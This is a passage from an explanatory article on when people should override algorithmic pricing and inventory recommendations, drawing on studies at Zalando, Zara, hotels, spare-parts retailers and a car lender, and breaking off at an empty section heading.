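Psychologists call this a *broken-leg* case, after a 1954 example from Paul Meehl. A model may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema on a given evening, but still be wrong when that person has just broken a leg.

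The experiment provides weak evidence that salespeople do have such knowledge. When salespeople in the treatment group changed a price in the opposite direction to the recommendation, clients accepted 52% of the lines with raised prices and 60% of those with lowered prices. For similar changes in the control group, clients accepted 26% and 43%. Salespeople who saw a recommendation and went against it may have had a good reason. But the treatment group had only 101 such lines, and the salespeople chose which prices to change this way, so other differences between the lines could explain the result.

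The simulation may undervalue this knowledge. Its demand model relies mostly on recorded facts, with a statistical correction for prices that reflect something unrecorded. If the correction is incomplete, a high price for an urgent order will look like a mistake, and the router will learn to keep such orders away from people. A firm can limit the damage by letting staff take over quotes assigned to the model, as long as someone still talks to the client. The company was considering an online system that would show some customers a price and tell others to call an agent. Customers who got a price would have no phone call in which to mention the broken machine.

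### People change once the router is in place

Training data usually shows how people performed on the full mix of cases. A router changes the mix that people see, but the standard objective assumes that their accuracy on a given case doesn't depend on which other cases they get.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 226 people recruited online. Each participant sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some participants saw an even mix. For others, 90% of the pictures belonged to one class, as can happen when a router sends people mostly one kind of case. Participants classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time when the mix was even, but 62% of the time when 90% of the galaxies were smooth. The pictures came from the same pool in every group, so harder pictures do not explain the drop.

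This result is surprising because studies of airport screening have found that people miss rare items, whereas these participants made more mistakes on the common class. Pesenti and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who expect a balanced mix begin to doubt a long run of identical answers and switch when they shouldn't. A salesperson who receives mainly orders that deserve a high margin might likewise start to discount some of them needlessly. This is a guess, because the participants were not professionals, had no feedback and were not setting prices. The study varied how lopsided the mix of cases was, so it doesn't show what happens when all the cases are hard.

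Routing may also benefit staff. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on cases an AI had passed to them than when they worked on cases picked at random.

A firm must also decide whether to show its staff the model's price for the quotes assigned to them. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) cites several experiments in which working with an AI system influenced people's decisions. In one, by Bondi and colleagues (2022), participants who saw the model's prediction for a case it had deferred tended to anchor on that prediction. If salespeople do the same, their prices will drift towards the model's on the orders where the firm wanted a different opinion.

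### Old data about people

People's performance changes during the day even without a router. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A router trained on the daily average would send them too few cases early in the morning and too many later.

Mou and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by ignoring such changes. They trained routers to divide small photographs between a classifier and a simulated person, whose accuracy rose or fell over 50 pictures as it had in the records of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, a router that assumed constant accuracy got 90.4% of pictures right overall, and one that allowed for the change got 93.8%. For the other two, the improvement was two percentage points and one percentage point.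 The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, but there were only 200 answers from each annotator, so the smallest gain could have been chance. The annotators had given those answers long before, so this test could not show how people react when a router decides which cases they get.

Nearly all of the improvement came from learning a fixed pattern of decline. Without any feedback about the person's recent answers, the router lost at most 0.4 points. Feedback mattered more when the simulated person departed from the pattern. A pricing team is likely to depart from any fixed pattern too, because staff leave, new products arrive and competitors change their prices at unpredictable times. The team also gets worse feedback, since a client's refusal seldom shows whether the price was too high.

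The aluminium company's data became outdated quickly. Its average margin rose from 33% in early 2015 to 42% in late 2016, partly because management wanted higher margins. For the simulation, the researchers scaled the copies' prices using average margins from the same months they used for testing. The adjustment was probably small, but a company using the system live would not yet have had those averages.

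Once a router is running, it also limits the data the firm could use to correct it, because the firm learns how people perform only on the cases they receive. If a salesperson has a poor quarter and the router responds by sending nearly everything to the model, the firm will have few new quotes to show whether the salesperson has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally handing a case to a person just to collect feedback. A pricing firm could go further and randomly assign, say, 5% of its quotes to either the model or a salesperson. It would lose a little profit on some of them, but it could compare actual profits from the two on similar quotes, a comparison the aluminium study had to estimate.

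## What happens to profit when analysts override

A firm can measure what overrides are worth by blocking some of them at random, letting the rest take effect and comparing the profits. Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has done this twice. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports both experiments. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

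### How analysts override prices at Zalando

Every week, Zalando's software forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. An optimiser then picks the discount, from 0% to 70%, that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. It works within guardrails, including a limit on weekly price changes. The resulting price takes effect unless an analyst overrides it.

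The analysts are category managers, each in charge of one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear. They follow fashion trends that are hard to turn into data, and they may step in when a product looks overstocked. They can lower the algorithm's price but not raise it.

A category manager also sets the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm sets a separate discount for each. Suppose a coat costs Zalando €50 and sells for €100. A cut to €80 raises weekly sales from 10 to 30 in one country and from 40 to 44 in another. Weekly profit rises by €400 in the first country but falls by €680 in the second, so total profit falls by €280 a week.

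Pricing managers then approve the overrides for each country, in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits the country's constraints but don't consider individual prices, so a bad discount on one product can easily get through.

Overridden prices made up about 7% of all prices at the time of the study. They brought in 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. The overrides may have reduced profit, or managers may well have overridden prices on products that were already selling badly. Only a randomised test can separate the two explanations.

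### Blocking the overrides that looked worst

Zalando began with a pilot on the overrides it had least to lose by blocking. The researchers used the company's own tools to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, then ranked the overrides by the difference. Overrides ranked lowest when the prediction most strongly favoured the algorithm's price, and the pilot included only the bottom half.

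The experiment included 32,897 products in 12 countries and ran for 15 days. The researchers assigned whole groups of similar products to treatment or control, so that shoppers would be less likely to switch between a treated coat and a nearly identical control coat. They blocked overrides in the treatment group and allowed them in the control group. The category managers did not know about the experiment. To estimate the effect, the researchers compared how each group's results changed from the two weeks before the experiment.

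Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30%, cut unit sales by 65% and cut revenue by 60%. Profit rose by 237%. (The price figure is a difference in logarithms. As an ordinary percentage it is closer to 36%.)

The 237% is relative to the estimated profit if the overrides had stood, but the calculation ignores whether that figure was a profit or a loss. A rise of 237% could mean that a profit of €100 became €337, or that a loss of €100 became a profit of €137. Huelden and colleagues give no amounts in euros and do not say which it was. They report that when they split the pilot's products into two halves by rank, one half would have made a profit and the other a loss. The two partly cancel out in the average, which makes the base smaller and the percentage larger. The pilot gives strong evidence that these particular overrides lowered profit over the 15 days, but little indication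 of how much money Zalando gained by blocking them.

The ranking worked within the pilot. The gain in profit was 58% smaller for the better-ranked half than for the worse-ranked half, so the overrides predicted to be worst did hurt profit the most.

### Blocking every override

The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its rank. Managers had proposed and approved overrides for about 7% of product-country combinations. The table compares the effect of blocking on those combinations with the pilot's results. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

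| Overrides blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, bottom half of ranking | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% (+178% to +295%) |
| Larger experiment, all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (−29% to +4%) |
| Larger experiment, bottom half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (−9% to +30%) |
| Larger experiment, top half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% (−54% to −11%) |

On average, blocking overrides had no clear effect on profit. But blocking the top half of them cut profit by about a third, while blocking the bottom half may have raised it slightly or had no effect.

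Before the experiment began, the treated products were already earning 22% less than the control products, probably by chance. The 13% estimate of the average loss from blocking adjusts for this difference, so it is better than the estimate from a simpler comparison that doesn't. The simpler comparison gives a loss of 30%, which just reaches statistical significance.

Across Zalando's whole range, including products nobody overrode, profit was 3.6% lower when overrides were blocked, but the difference could be due to chance. Overridden products bring in about 7% of profit, so a 13% fall in their profit would lower the total by only about 0.9%. The experiment was not precise enough to detect a change that small.

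The bottom half of the ranking gave very different results in the two experiments, although the researchers chose it in the same way. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the larger experiment had too few of these products to find a significant gain. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the top of its confidence interval is 30%, far below the pilot's 237%. The overrides in the pilot were much deeper price cuts, some of the countries were different, and the pilot's percentage was calculated from an awkward base. A firm that hopes to triple its profit on such products by blocking bad overrides would be relying on the pilot alone. The larger experiment gives better evidence for keeping good overrides than for blocking bad ones.

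The company's own predictions can favour a manager's price over the one its optimiser chose, and Huelden and colleagues believe this is because of the guardrails. Suppose the forecast favours a 50% discount, but a guardrail stops the price from falling that far in one week. A manager who overrides the guardrail and sets a 50% discount is making the choice the software would have made without it. The guardrail protects the company if the forecast is wrong, and the manager's agreement is a reason to trust the forecast.

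Neither experiment tested this explanation. Zalando could test it by letting the algorithm cross the guardrail on some products without a manager's agreement. If those products earned just as much, the company could loosen the guardrail and save the manager's time.

### Unsold stock

Huelden and colleagues do not explain how their profit figures treat unsold stock, and they report no results from after the experiments. This matters a lot in fashion, where managers often cut prices to clear stock before the season ends.

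Suppose a pair of boots costs Zalando €50. The algorithm sets the price at €60, and a manager cuts it to €45. With the override, Zalando sells 100 pairs in two weeks and loses €500. Without it, Zalando sells 35 pairs and makes €350. Over those two weeks, blocking the override appears to leave Zalando €850 better off.

But 65 more pairs are still in the warehouse. If Zalando later has to sell them at €30, it loses another €1,300, bringing its total loss to €950, nearly twice the loss from the manager's discount. Blocking the override is better than allowing the discount only if the leftover boots sell for more than about €37. The pilot also had far fewer sales at a higher price, so its gain could have shrunk or even disappeared by the end of the season.

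The short experiment can also make overrides look more profitable than they are. Some shoppers who buy at the manager's discount would otherwise have paid more a week or two later. If they would have bought after the experiment ended, the results don't include that lost sale. This could have exaggerated the profit from the top half of the ranking.

Because managers could only cut prices, the experiments also say nothing about overrides that raise them, like the hotel manager's extra £45.

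### Changing the decision or changing the forecast

Two experiments at retailers of spare parts found opposite effects on profit. Both concern stock rather than prices.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, tested a tool that recommended which products to remove from which stores. The retailer's merchants could overrule it and keep the products on sale. For each product, the retailer followed the tool's recommendation in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

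Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. This makes sense if the tool had little sales history for the newer products, while a merchant might know, for example, that a popular car was reaching the age when its brakes wear out. Kesavan and Kushwaha's profit figures account for leftover stock, but leaving it out did not change the pattern.

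In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants changed the demand forecast instead, and an inventory algorithm then used their figures. The experiment, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than under full automation. Only 521 products were in the growth stage, so the higher profit is unlikely to be due to a large share of new products.

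One possible reason is that merchants have less to estimate when they change a forecast. A merchant who expects demand for a part to double can enter that and let the algorithm work out the decision. To override the final decision well, the merchant would also have to estimate each store's sales and the cost of holding the stock. But neither experiment compared the two kinds of override directly, and merchants made somewhat different kinds of decisions in the two experiments.

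### Car dealers and loan rates

American car dealers often arrange loans for their customers. The lender quotes an interest rate, and the dealer negotiates the final rate with the customer, within limits. If the final rate is higher, the dealer profits from the difference. In *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin analysed more than two million approved loans from one lender, starting in 2009. On loans without a promotional rate, dealers changed the lender's rate 60% of the time, usually by raising it.

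Nobody randomised these changes, so Phillips and colleagues had to estimate what customers would have done at other rates. A simple comparison would mislead, because dealers tend to offer lower rates to customers who might otherwise walk away. Those customers then turn down loans at low rates while keener customers accept high ones, so the rate seems to have little effect on demand.

To correct for this, the researchers used the average rate on similar loans in other regions during the same month, which a dealer's hunch about one customer can't affect. With the correction, a 1% rise in the rate (from 5% to 5.05%, for example) lowered the safest borrowers' chance of taking the loan by about 1.1%, compared with an uncorrected estimate of 0.38%.

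The average loan earned a profit of $2,888. Phillips and colleagues estimate that it would have earned $2,562 (11.3% less) at the rates they would expect if dealers had no discretion, or $2,632 (8.9% less) at the rates the lender quoted. These profits include the dealer's share, so the lender's own gain from discretion may have been smaller.

The researchers then calculated the most profitable rate for each loan in the last 12 months of data. These rates would have earned an average of $3,150 per loan, 20% more than the $2,626 the loans actually earned. Adding the dealers' usual changes to these better rates would have added only $17 per loan. Phillips explains in Columbia Business School's *dealing data* that local negotiation can add a lot of value when the central prices are poor, but much less when the company sets them well.

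The 20% is less certain than the 11% because the same kind of model chose the rates and estimated what they would earn. The aluminium retailer's simulation has the same weakness.

Dealers' overrides helped most with the safest borrowers, on whom profit would have been 14% lower at the lender's rates. On the riskiest borrowers, whose rates dealers had cut by 6% on average, profit would have been 2% higher at the lender's rates. Phillips and colleagues suggest that dealers made these cuts because they did not directly bear the risk of default.

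Profit also doesn't measure whether the changes were fair. Phillips and colleagues mention several class actions accusing car lenders of letting dealers' discretion lead to discrimination.

### When changing a forecast makes it more accurate

Let *e* be the amount by which real demand exceeds the software's forecast, and *a* the amount the analyst adds to it. The new forecast is more accurate only if

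*0 < a/e < 2*

An analyst's adjustment improves a forecast only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the amount needed. Suppose the software forecasts 100 sales and the real figure is 120. Adding 30 halves the error, from 20 to 10. Adding 50 increases it to 30, even though the analyst correctly expected higher demand. Large adjustments can therefore help the most, but they also do the most damage when the analyst is wrong. Small adjustments can't improve the forecast much, and they still take time.

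For *Against Your Better Judgment?*, Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters and carried out four case studies. They found that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they followed basic principles, such as limiting how often people adjust the software's figures. Their findings are about accuracy, and more accurate forecasts don't necessarily raise profit. At the US airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, inflated forecasts offset an optimiser that priced too low, so making only the forecasts more accurate might have lost money.

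The limited direct evidence from airlines favours involving analysts. *Decision biases in revenue management revisited* describes a 2003 field study by Zeni and a 2007 analysis by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues of revenue and bookings at a US airline. Both found that analysts and algorithms together can outperform full automation, but the paper's summary gives no figure for the gain.

*Decision biases in revenue management revisited* also includes a laboratory experiment that suggests where analysts may struggle. Participants had to sell a limited stock to customers who arrived one at a time. They coped well enough when the number of arrivals varied over the selling period, but did worse when customers became willing to pay more as the deadline approached, as often happens when business travellers book late. Participants who set prices tended to base them on what the next customer would probably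 pay, when they should also have considered what a later customer might pay for the same unit. The participants had no recommendation to override, so the experiment doesn't show how often this weakness leads analysts to replace a good recommendation with a worse price.

### What the algorithm learns from an override

An override also changes the data that the algorithm will learn from.

Overrides sometimes help by giving the software data it could not get by repeating its own price. Suppose a hotel's software has always charged €100 on weekday nights and sold about 50 rooms. With only one price in the data, it can't estimate how guests would respond to another. An analyst then tries €120 on a similar night and sells 42 rooms. If nothing else has changed, each extra euro reduces sales by 0.4 of a room, and the price that brings in the most revenue is €112.50.

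The same override can also distort the software's later prices. Suppose the analyst charges €120 because of a concert nearby, and the hotel still sells 50 rooms. If the data don't record the concert, it looks as if guests don't mind paying more, and the software may then overprice ordinary nights.

In Phillips and colleagues' loan data, the supposedly best rates averaged around 30% under the model that ignored dealers' reasons for changing rates, and 7.7% under the corrected model. The comparison isn't exact, because the corrected model's rates were capped at two percentage points above the lender's rate and the other model's evidently were not, but no lender could have used the uncorrected model to set its rates.

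The economist Maxime Cohen and three co-authors have modelled this problem in "Human-in-the-Loop Dynamic Pricing". CRA, the consultancy where Cohen works, reports in its summary, *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), that a manager and an algorithm together can beat either alone, but only if the manager's judgment differs enough from the algorithm's to help the algorithm learn and isn't so biased that it cancels out the algorithm's advantages.

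According to CRA, the value of an override depends most on its timing. Early overrides are valuable because they improve what the algorithm learns, while later ones are most valuable when they correct its errors. In the hotel example, the software learns a lot from the first night at €120. After 200 nights at a range of prices, it learns almost nothing from another night at €120, so the override is worthwhile only if it increases profit that night. CRA gives neither the model's assumptions nor the size of the gains, so these results are useful as ideas to test, not as evidence about any particular firm.

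*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) sets out its assumptions in full for a related model. A *bandit* is an algorithm that learns by trying options and seeing which do best. Here it recommends a price for a holiday rental, and

*price charged = recommended price with probability p(x), manager's own price with probability 1 − p(x)*

where *x* stands for the recorded circumstances. If *p(x)* is always 1, the algorithm has full control. If it is always 0, the manager ignores the algorithm completely.

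Both the chance of acceptance and the manager's own price depend only on *x*. The manager in this model therefore never knows about a concert that is missing from the data, and is as likely to accept an absurd price as a sensible one. Real managers are presumably more likely to reject unusual prices. If they reject every high price, for example, the algorithm will never get data on what high prices would earn.

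Firms can reduce these problems by storing the recommended price, the analyst's price and the reason for each override. If the hotel's software has a record of the concert, it can treat that night as a special case. The hotel can also check later whether the analyst's reason was sound.

### Which overrides are worth keeping

Overrides are most likely to help when the analyst knows something the software doesn't and the software performs poorly without that information. The clearest evidence comes from the spare-parts retailer, where merchants did better on growing products and worse on established ones. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer similarly found that salespeople's prices earned more than their models' prices on unusual quotes. But the advantage may not last. The car dealers' changes added a good deal of profit with the lender's existing rates but almost none with better ones, so a firm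 that improves its software should test its overrides again.

An override should also cover only what the analyst knows about. A Zalando manager may know that a coat isn't selling in one country, but the manager's discount applies in every country. When the company blocked overrides, prices varied more between countries. This confirms that managers' discounts were more uniform than the algorithm's, but it doesn't prove that the uniformity caused the losses. Zalando could test this by letting managers choose the countries for each discount.

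Sometimes an analyst knows that a price is unreasonable without knowing the right one. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse an alternative in which the analyst sets a guardrail and the algorithm decides within it. This can help when, for example, the algorithm ignores competitors' decisions, because the analyst can rule out a price that would start a price war and still let the algorithm choose the exact price.

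Zalando's ranking can screen overrides before they take effect, but it depends on the same software the overrides are meant to correct. If the forecast doesn't reflect that a jacket is about to go out of fashion, a manager's well-judged discount will rank low. The larger experiment found no clear gain from blocking the bottom half, so asking managers to explain low-ranked overrides would be safer than blocking them all automatically.

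## Why analysts reject or ignore sound recommendations

Analysts sometimes reject recommendations that would have earned their firm more money, even when their own pay rises with revenue. Managers at the Spanish fashion chain Zara seem to have done this for several years after the company gave them pricing software that had performed well in a pilot.

### Zara's clearance sales

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines seven of Zara's end-of-season clearance sales, from winter 2010 to winter 2013. These sales usually last 10 to 12 weeks. One manager per country sets the markdowns, usually every week, with help from a small committee.

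Before the software arrived, managers worked from a weekly report on stock and sales. For each group of products at the same price, the report showed how long the stock would last:

*weeks of stock left = items in stock ÷ items sold per week*

Managers generally cut a price if the stock would outlast the sale. They also cut prices to merge two price groups. Under Zara's rules, merged groups had to stay together until the sale ended, so each merger left managers with one fewer decision to make every week.

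This rule of thumb can lose revenue. Suppose a store has 100 jackets and can sell 80 of them at €40 or all 100 at €30. An analyst following the rule would choose €30, which brings in €3,000. Keeping the price at €40 brings in €3,200, even if the last 20 jackets are worth nothing.

Zara's software forecast demand and looked for the prices that would bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it gradually elsewhere. Managers had to use it in countries where Zara owned the stores, but they could override its prices. In franchise countries, where another company ran the stores, managers could ignore it. Zara expected both groups to follow its recommendations because their incentive pay was proportional to revenue.

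In the winter 2010 sale, they often didn't:

| Market | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-owned | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchise | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut prices when the software recommended no change. The median markdown it recommended in a given week was zero, while the median markdown managers chose was about 20%.

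Stock levels influenced these decisions. For each extra week the stock would last, the chance of an override rose by 0.9 percentage points in company-owned markets and 1.0 in franchise markets. The overrides also became larger.

Workload had opposite effects in the two types of market. Each additional price group within a product range made an override 2.6 points more likely in company-owned markets but 1.5 points less likely in franchise markets, though the franchise result is statistically weaker. When they had too many prices to set, managers in company-owned markets apparently went back to merging groups, while franchise managers left more of the work to the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the company's own managers, who worked side by side at headquarters in Spain, may have felt they had to prove themselves, but this is a guess because the data don't measure pressure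 from colleagues.

Managers who still followed the old rule would be expected to produce these patterns, but the patterns don't prove that they followed it, as Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge. Managers may also have had good reasons to doubt the forecasts for slow-selling products. The study shows when managers departed from the recommendations, but not how much each override earned or lost. Because the software raised revenue in the pilot, many of the overrides probably lost money, but some may have been right.

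### A revenue figure that managers could interpret

Zara had modelled the software's screen on the old reports, so stock and sales figures were still prominent. In summer 2011 it added a revenue measure:

*Y = 100 × clearance revenue so far ÷ value of the starting stock at regular prices*

A product range that started with €100,000 of stock and has earned €45,000 has a Y of 45. The starting stock is fixed, so the prices that maximise revenue also maximise Y. Displaying Y had no clear effect on adherence in franchise markets.

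A year later, Zara began showing managers their own Y from the same week of the previous year's sale next to the current one. Adherence in franchise markets, which was 46.4% in winter 2010, then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to company-owned markets. This is probably because a manager who can't judge whether 45 is good on its own can still see that it is better than last year's 41.

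Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Part of this pattern may be chance, because people with unusually low or high scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, but that would not explain why overall average adherence rose.

Zara changed everyone's screen at once, so no group kept the old one for comparison. The managers in company-owned markets had helped design the changes. If the new screen raised their adherence too, the 9.5 points understate its effect. But something else may have changed in the franchise markets that year.

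By winter 2013, adherence and Y were both higher overall than in 2010, though average adherence was still below 70%. The increases are encouraging, but changes in collections and economic conditions over those three years could also have affected Y.

### Four causes of low adherence

Attachment to an old method is one of at least four plausible reasons analysts often don't follow recommendations, and each should show up differently in the firm's records.

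| Cause | What the firm might see | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm aversion after a visible error | Overrides increase after a bad recommendation, even on unrelated products | A fair record of the software's results and the analyst's |
| Attachment to an old method | New prices match what the old rule would have given | Feedback on the right goal, with a reference point |
| Private information | Overrides earn more than the recommended prices would have | A way to enter the information into the software |
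| The effort of acting | Old prices stay in place, and analysts rarely type in new ones | Auto-accept, or fewer steps to approve a price |

Research on algorithm aversion often starts from a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. As Garcia and colleagues summarise it, people have little tolerance for a machine's errors and would rather rely on less precise advice from a person. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite other studies in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, sometimes even when the algorithm was wrong.

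The Zara study did not track what managers did after a recommendation turned out badly, so it can't show whether algorithm aversion caused any of their overrides. Most of the evidence for algorithm aversion comes from fields other than pricing.

Even someone with no prejudice against software can keep rejecting good advice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person learns how well a machine performs only from the cases where they choose to act. As a result, a perfectly rational person can keep overruling a good machine indefinitely. Similarly, a pricing manager who marks down every slow-selling coat never finds out what the coats would have earned at the software's higher price.

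Private information is different because it can justify an override. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of warehouses run by the Chinese company Alibaba, where software recommended a box for each order but did not account for goods that can be folded or squashed. Packers could see which goods these were and sometimes chose a smaller box. The metal retailer's salespeople may have had similar knowledge of their clients. An analyst who has such knowledge and one who mistakenly believes they do will give the same explanation, so a firm will find it hard to tell them apart.

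### How hotel managers explain their overrides

*Application of Heuristics to Revenue Management Systems Override Decision-Making* (Mohammed and Denizci Guillet, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 people who override hotel pricing systems, followed by a survey of 172. A *heuristic* is a mental shortcut for making decisions quickly.

Eleven of the interviewees mainly used *anchoring*, which means adjusting towards a reference value such as last year's room rate or a revenue target. They tended to change the system's inputs and let it recalculate. Some believed the system would learn from the change, and others were following company policy. One said his company also had a performance target that limited the number of overrides.

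The other nine mainly showed what the researchers call *overconfidence*. They trusted their own knowledge of the market more than the software and tended to replace its prices directly. One interviewee said, "The human brain is more powerful than the computer." The nine also complained that they couldn't see how the system reached its results, and pointed to their years of local experience.

In the survey, managers who scored higher on overconfidence rated their hotel's performance lower relative to its competitors, while those who scored higher on anchoring rated it higher. But managers who scored higher on anchoring also rated their overrides as less effective. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet had predicted the opposite, although they mark the prediction as supported in their results table.

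The survey is weak evidence about hotel profits. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, conferences and professional associations, and nearly three-quarters of the respondents worked at five-star hotels. The managers assessed their own overrides and their hotels' performance. A check using room rates and occupancy gave similar results, but the managers had supplied those figures too. The questionnaire also could not test whether a manager who claimed to know the local market better than the software really did.

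The survey also can't show how often hotels override their systems, because the researchers excluded people who never do. Records from the pricing system are better evidence of override rates than industry surveys, which rely on what managers remember and are willing to report.

### Slow managers and exaggerated advice

Managers may also ignore a recommendation because they are busy, even if they would have agreed with it. The nine hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied were family-run, with about 50 rooms each, and their managers spent only a small part of the week on pricing.

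On a given day, managers changed fewer than 1% of prices if the recommendation had stayed the same since their last change, but over 11% if it had moved by more than 10%. They matched large recommended changes exactly in 95% of cases, compared with 84% overall.

Effort is a better explanation than distrust of the software for how managers respond to recommendations. A large change gets the attention of even a busy manager, who is more likely to click "accept" than to work out another price. If managers mainly distrusted the software, they would probably check its most drastic recommendations more carefully.

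Garcia and colleagues built a model of this behaviour. It measures everything as a change from the current price:

*best price change = x + y + z*

*lost profit = η × (actual change − best change)²*

Here *x* is the information the software has. The manager's own information is *y*, which she thinks of once she considers the room (for instance, that the hotel's chef is on leave), and *z*, which she learns only by thinking harder. The constant *η* sets how costly a pricing error is.

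After seeing the recommendation, the manager can keep the old price with no effort. If she spends some effort, she learns *y* and can copy the recommendation. If she spends more, she learns *z* and types in her own price.

The company that designs the software also wants the hotel to do well, because it advertises its customers' revenue gains. But it does none of the manager's work, so it would like her to change prices more often than she thinks is worthwhile. It can encourage her by exaggerating the recommended change, which makes the old price look more outdated.

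Suppose a room costs €100 and the software's information points to €110. The company exaggerates the change by a factor of 1.2 and recommends €112. The manager has learned to expect this and correctly infers €110. If we ignore anything she knows herself and measure loss as the square of the error in euros, keeping the old price gives a loss of 100 (10²) and copying €112 gives a loss of 4 (2²). Accepting therefore reduces the loss by 96, so she accepts if her effort counts as 80 on the same scale.

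Now suppose the company recommends an honest €110. The manager still expects exaggeration, so she thinks the best price is about €108.30. She calculates that accepting the recommendation would save only about 67, which is less than her effort is worth, so she leaves the room at €100. The company therefore has a reason to keep exaggerating even though the manager expects it. The exaggeration has a limit, because the further the recommendation is from the best price, the more the hotel loses whenever she copies it.

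Garcia and colleagues had no access to the pricing algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from the managers' behaviour. When managers typed in a price, they changed it by an average of 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. On its own, this figure implies that recommendations exaggerated changes by a factor of 1.39. But managers are most likely to type in a price when their own information contradicts the software. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated a factor of 1.2 for all the hotels together. Their estimates for individual hotels imply factors of about 1.1 to 1.7, although the paper's introduction says 1.05 to 1.5.

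The evidence for exaggeration is indirect. The booking records could look much the same if the recommendations were not exaggerated and managers moved only part of the way towards them out of habit or distrust. The researchers got similar estimates when they stopped assuming that the company exaggerates by the amount that serves it best, but they still assumed that managers correctly judge the exaggeration. A direct test would compare the recommendations with the software's own estimates of the best prices.

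The researchers then estimated how much profit the hotels lost by charging the wrong prices. The table shows the losses for three of the nine hotels, on a scale where the loss from never changing a price is 100.

| Hotel | Managers decide, with recommendations | Software decides alone, without exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| C | 96.7 | 72.7 |
| G | 96.8 | 64.3 |

Across the nine hotels, managers avoided only about 1% to 3% of this loss from mispricing, not counting the value of their effort. Full automation would have avoided 4% to 36%. The researchers give no amounts in euros, and these percentages come from a simulation, since none of the hotels handed its pricing over to the software.

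About 80% of the gain from automation would come from changing prices more often, 10% from removing the exaggeration and 10% from sparing managers the effort of processing information. The managers also had potentially valuable information. At hotel A, the software could predict only about 4% of the variation in the best price, and in the model the manager could discover the rest. The simulation did not include a system that accepts recommendations automatically but lets managers override them. Such a system might combine frequent updates with local knowledge.

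### Advice for people who follow only some of it

People often follow only some of their software's recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a consumer electronics company whose experts were still overriding more than 80% of their inventory software's recommendations after a year. Software usually recommends the plan that works best if the user follows every step, but that plan may be a bad one if the user follows only some of them.

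Suppose a shop has 100 coats. Its manager would normally cut the price to €70 now and sell them all for €7,000. The software recommends selling 40 at €100 now and the other 60 at €60 later, for a total of €7,600. But if the manager keeps the price at €100 now and later rejects the cut to €60, going only to €90, the shop sells just 15 more. It takes in €5,350 and has 45 coats left over.

If the manager is 50% likely to follow each step, the software's plan brings in about €6,740 on average, less than the shop would have earned with no advice. The plan is worth starting only if the manager is more than about 73% likely to accept the later discount. Otherwise the software should recommend €70 straight away.

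Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a general method for finding such recommendations. Their basic model is

*action taken = recommended action with probability θ, usual action with probability 1 − θ*

where *θ* is the adherence level. Instead of looking for the plan that would work best if people followed it completely, the method looks for the one that gives the best results after this mixing. If the firm knows *θ* and people's usual actions, the adjusted advice does at least as well on average as giving no advice. The ordinary plan has no such guarantee. In one of the researchers' examples, people have to follow it more than 95% of the time before it beats having no advice at all.

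Adjusting recommendations for how often people follow them matters only when one decision affects the next. If a metal retailer has plenty of stock, today's quote barely affects tomorrow's, so the best recommendation is the same however often salespeople follow it. Hotels and clearance sales are different because today's price determines how much is left to sell.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tested the method in simulations of machine repair and medical treatment, but not pricing. In the repair problem, ignoring partial adherence reduced the achievable return by up to 13.3% when the operator's habit was never to repair the machine. With a more sensible habit, the reduction was at most 4%.

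Their basic model also assumes that adherence doesn't depend on what the software recommends. The hotel managers were far more likely to act when the recommended change was large, so a pricing version would have to let adherence vary with the size of the change.

### When higher adherence means better prices

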